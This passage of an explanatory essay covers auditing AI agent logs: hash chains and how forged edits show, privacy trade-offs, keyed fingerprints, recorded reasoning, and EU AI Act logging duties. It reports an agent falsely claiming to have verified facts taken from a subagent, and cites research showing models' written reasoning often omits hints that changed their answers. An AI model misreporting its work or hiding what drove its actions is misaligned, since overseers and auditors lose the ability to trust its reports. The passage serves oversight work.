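Someone who changes only the amount leaves a mismatch, because entry 2 no longer produces the fingerprint 987. Changing that fingerprint to 587 moves the mismatch to entry 3. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint, which changes the last one from 504 to 104. An auditor who receives only the rewritten log finds a consistent chain, but one who received the 504 on the day of the refund can see that the log has changed.

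The toy function is easy to cheat, since a refund of £58.00 gives the same fingerprints as £48.00. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. But even a perfect hash chain leaves several questions open:

- The entries may have been false from the start. A chain would have faithfully preserved the altered outputs in the Hugging Face transcripts.
- The log may lack entries. A call that never reached the logger leaves no gap, and deleting the latest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An auditor notices the deletion only by having a later fingerprint or some other record of the missing events.
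- Anyone can calculate a chain. To show who wrote it and when, the log also needs a digital signature and a timestamp from an independent source.

Wang and colleagues distinguish logs that a program simply writes, logs that reveal tampering, and attested logs, which also provide assurance about their origin. They found no mention of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the tracing and provenance systems they compared, though the systems may still have these protections. Without such protections, an auditor can trust a trace only as much as they trust whoever holds it.

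### Privacy and missing arguments

Many tracing services omit arguments and outputs by default, although these are the data an auditor needs most. Of Cloudflare's three ready-made ways to trace an agent, two omit messages, arguments and results unless the developer chooses to record them. The third, for the Flue framework, stores them by default. Cloudflare may also truncate long arguments and results, and it warns that its traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation".

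If a trace omits arguments and outputs, the run that refunded the right Dana looks the same as the run that refunded the wrong one. The trace could still help a developer find a slow tool, but an auditor couldn't tell who received the money.

The omission is reasonable because the full trace contains a customer's name, address and purchases. Keeping it for every run creates a second copy of the customer database, often held by another company. A shop could reduce the risk by storing only the arguments of calls that pay money or send messages, not those of harmless lookups, and restricting who can read the stored arguments.

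A log can sometimes store a fingerprint of the data instead of the data itself. If it stores a fingerprint of a customer's email address, an auditor who already has the address can check whether it matches. The fingerprint has to depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone with the log could recover something like a four-digit customer number by trying all 10,000 possibilities. An auditor who doesn't know which address to test learns little from the fingerprint, so this method suits a specific complaint better than an open-ended investigation.

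Deleting personal data can also break a hash chain. A logger can avoid this by storing each call's arguments separately and putting only their keyed fingerprints in the chain. The shop can then delete a customer's details and keep a verifiable record that a call took place, though the details are no longer available as evidence.

### Recorded reasoning

Some traces contain the reasoning that the model wrote before each call. This text may not show why the model acted, because it is another output of the model rather than a measurement of the computation that led to the action. Wang and colleagues therefore class a link that rests on stated reasoning as a declaration by the agent, the weakest of their categories. A model may cite a document that it didn't use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions.

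In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a known influence on their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These are older models answering questions without tools, so the figures don't carry over to current agents, but the results show that a plausible explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

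An agent can also misreport its own work. In the 2026 search for a historian's essay, the agent claimed to have verified facts that it had taken from a subagent without checking. A reader could catch this because the trace records searches as calls. It has no such record of motives, so an auditor can check an agent's account of its actions more easily than its account of its reasons.

Recorded reasoning can still be useful evidence. It showed investigators where to look in the Hugging Face transcripts, and it can reveal a plan that the calls alone would not. If the refund agent writes "the customer in Leeds ordered a lamp, so she must be the right one", the auditor has a good hypothesis about the mistake. A replay with the lamp removed from the Leeds customer's order would test it.

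### Logging duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists EU safety laws for products that may contain AI. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both.

Under Article 12(1), high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 12*. Paragraph 2, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

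- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- letting the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, these logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

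Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, can set a different period. Cloudflare keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan, so a company with a six-month duty would have to export them.

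*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial edition. A company planning how long to keep its logs should also check the amended text of Articles 19 and 26(6).

Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, but they were still unfinished in mid-2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had just reached its final draft in June. A related European standard, EN 18229-1, is the one intended to support the AI Act directly, according to the German engineering association VDE. It entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as its publication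 date. If the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk, justify their criteria, and document what happens if the log runs out of memory. They must also identify what protection the log's integrity needs, but the draft's general requirements do not prescribe a particular method, such as a hash chain.

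Neither Article 12 nor the draft's rules for selecting events requires a record of every tool call. A provider could leave out a routine lookup that has no bearing on the three purposes. The provider would find it much harder to justify leaving out a call that rejects a job applicant, or the arguments that show which applicant it rejected, because the deployer could hardly monitor the system without them.
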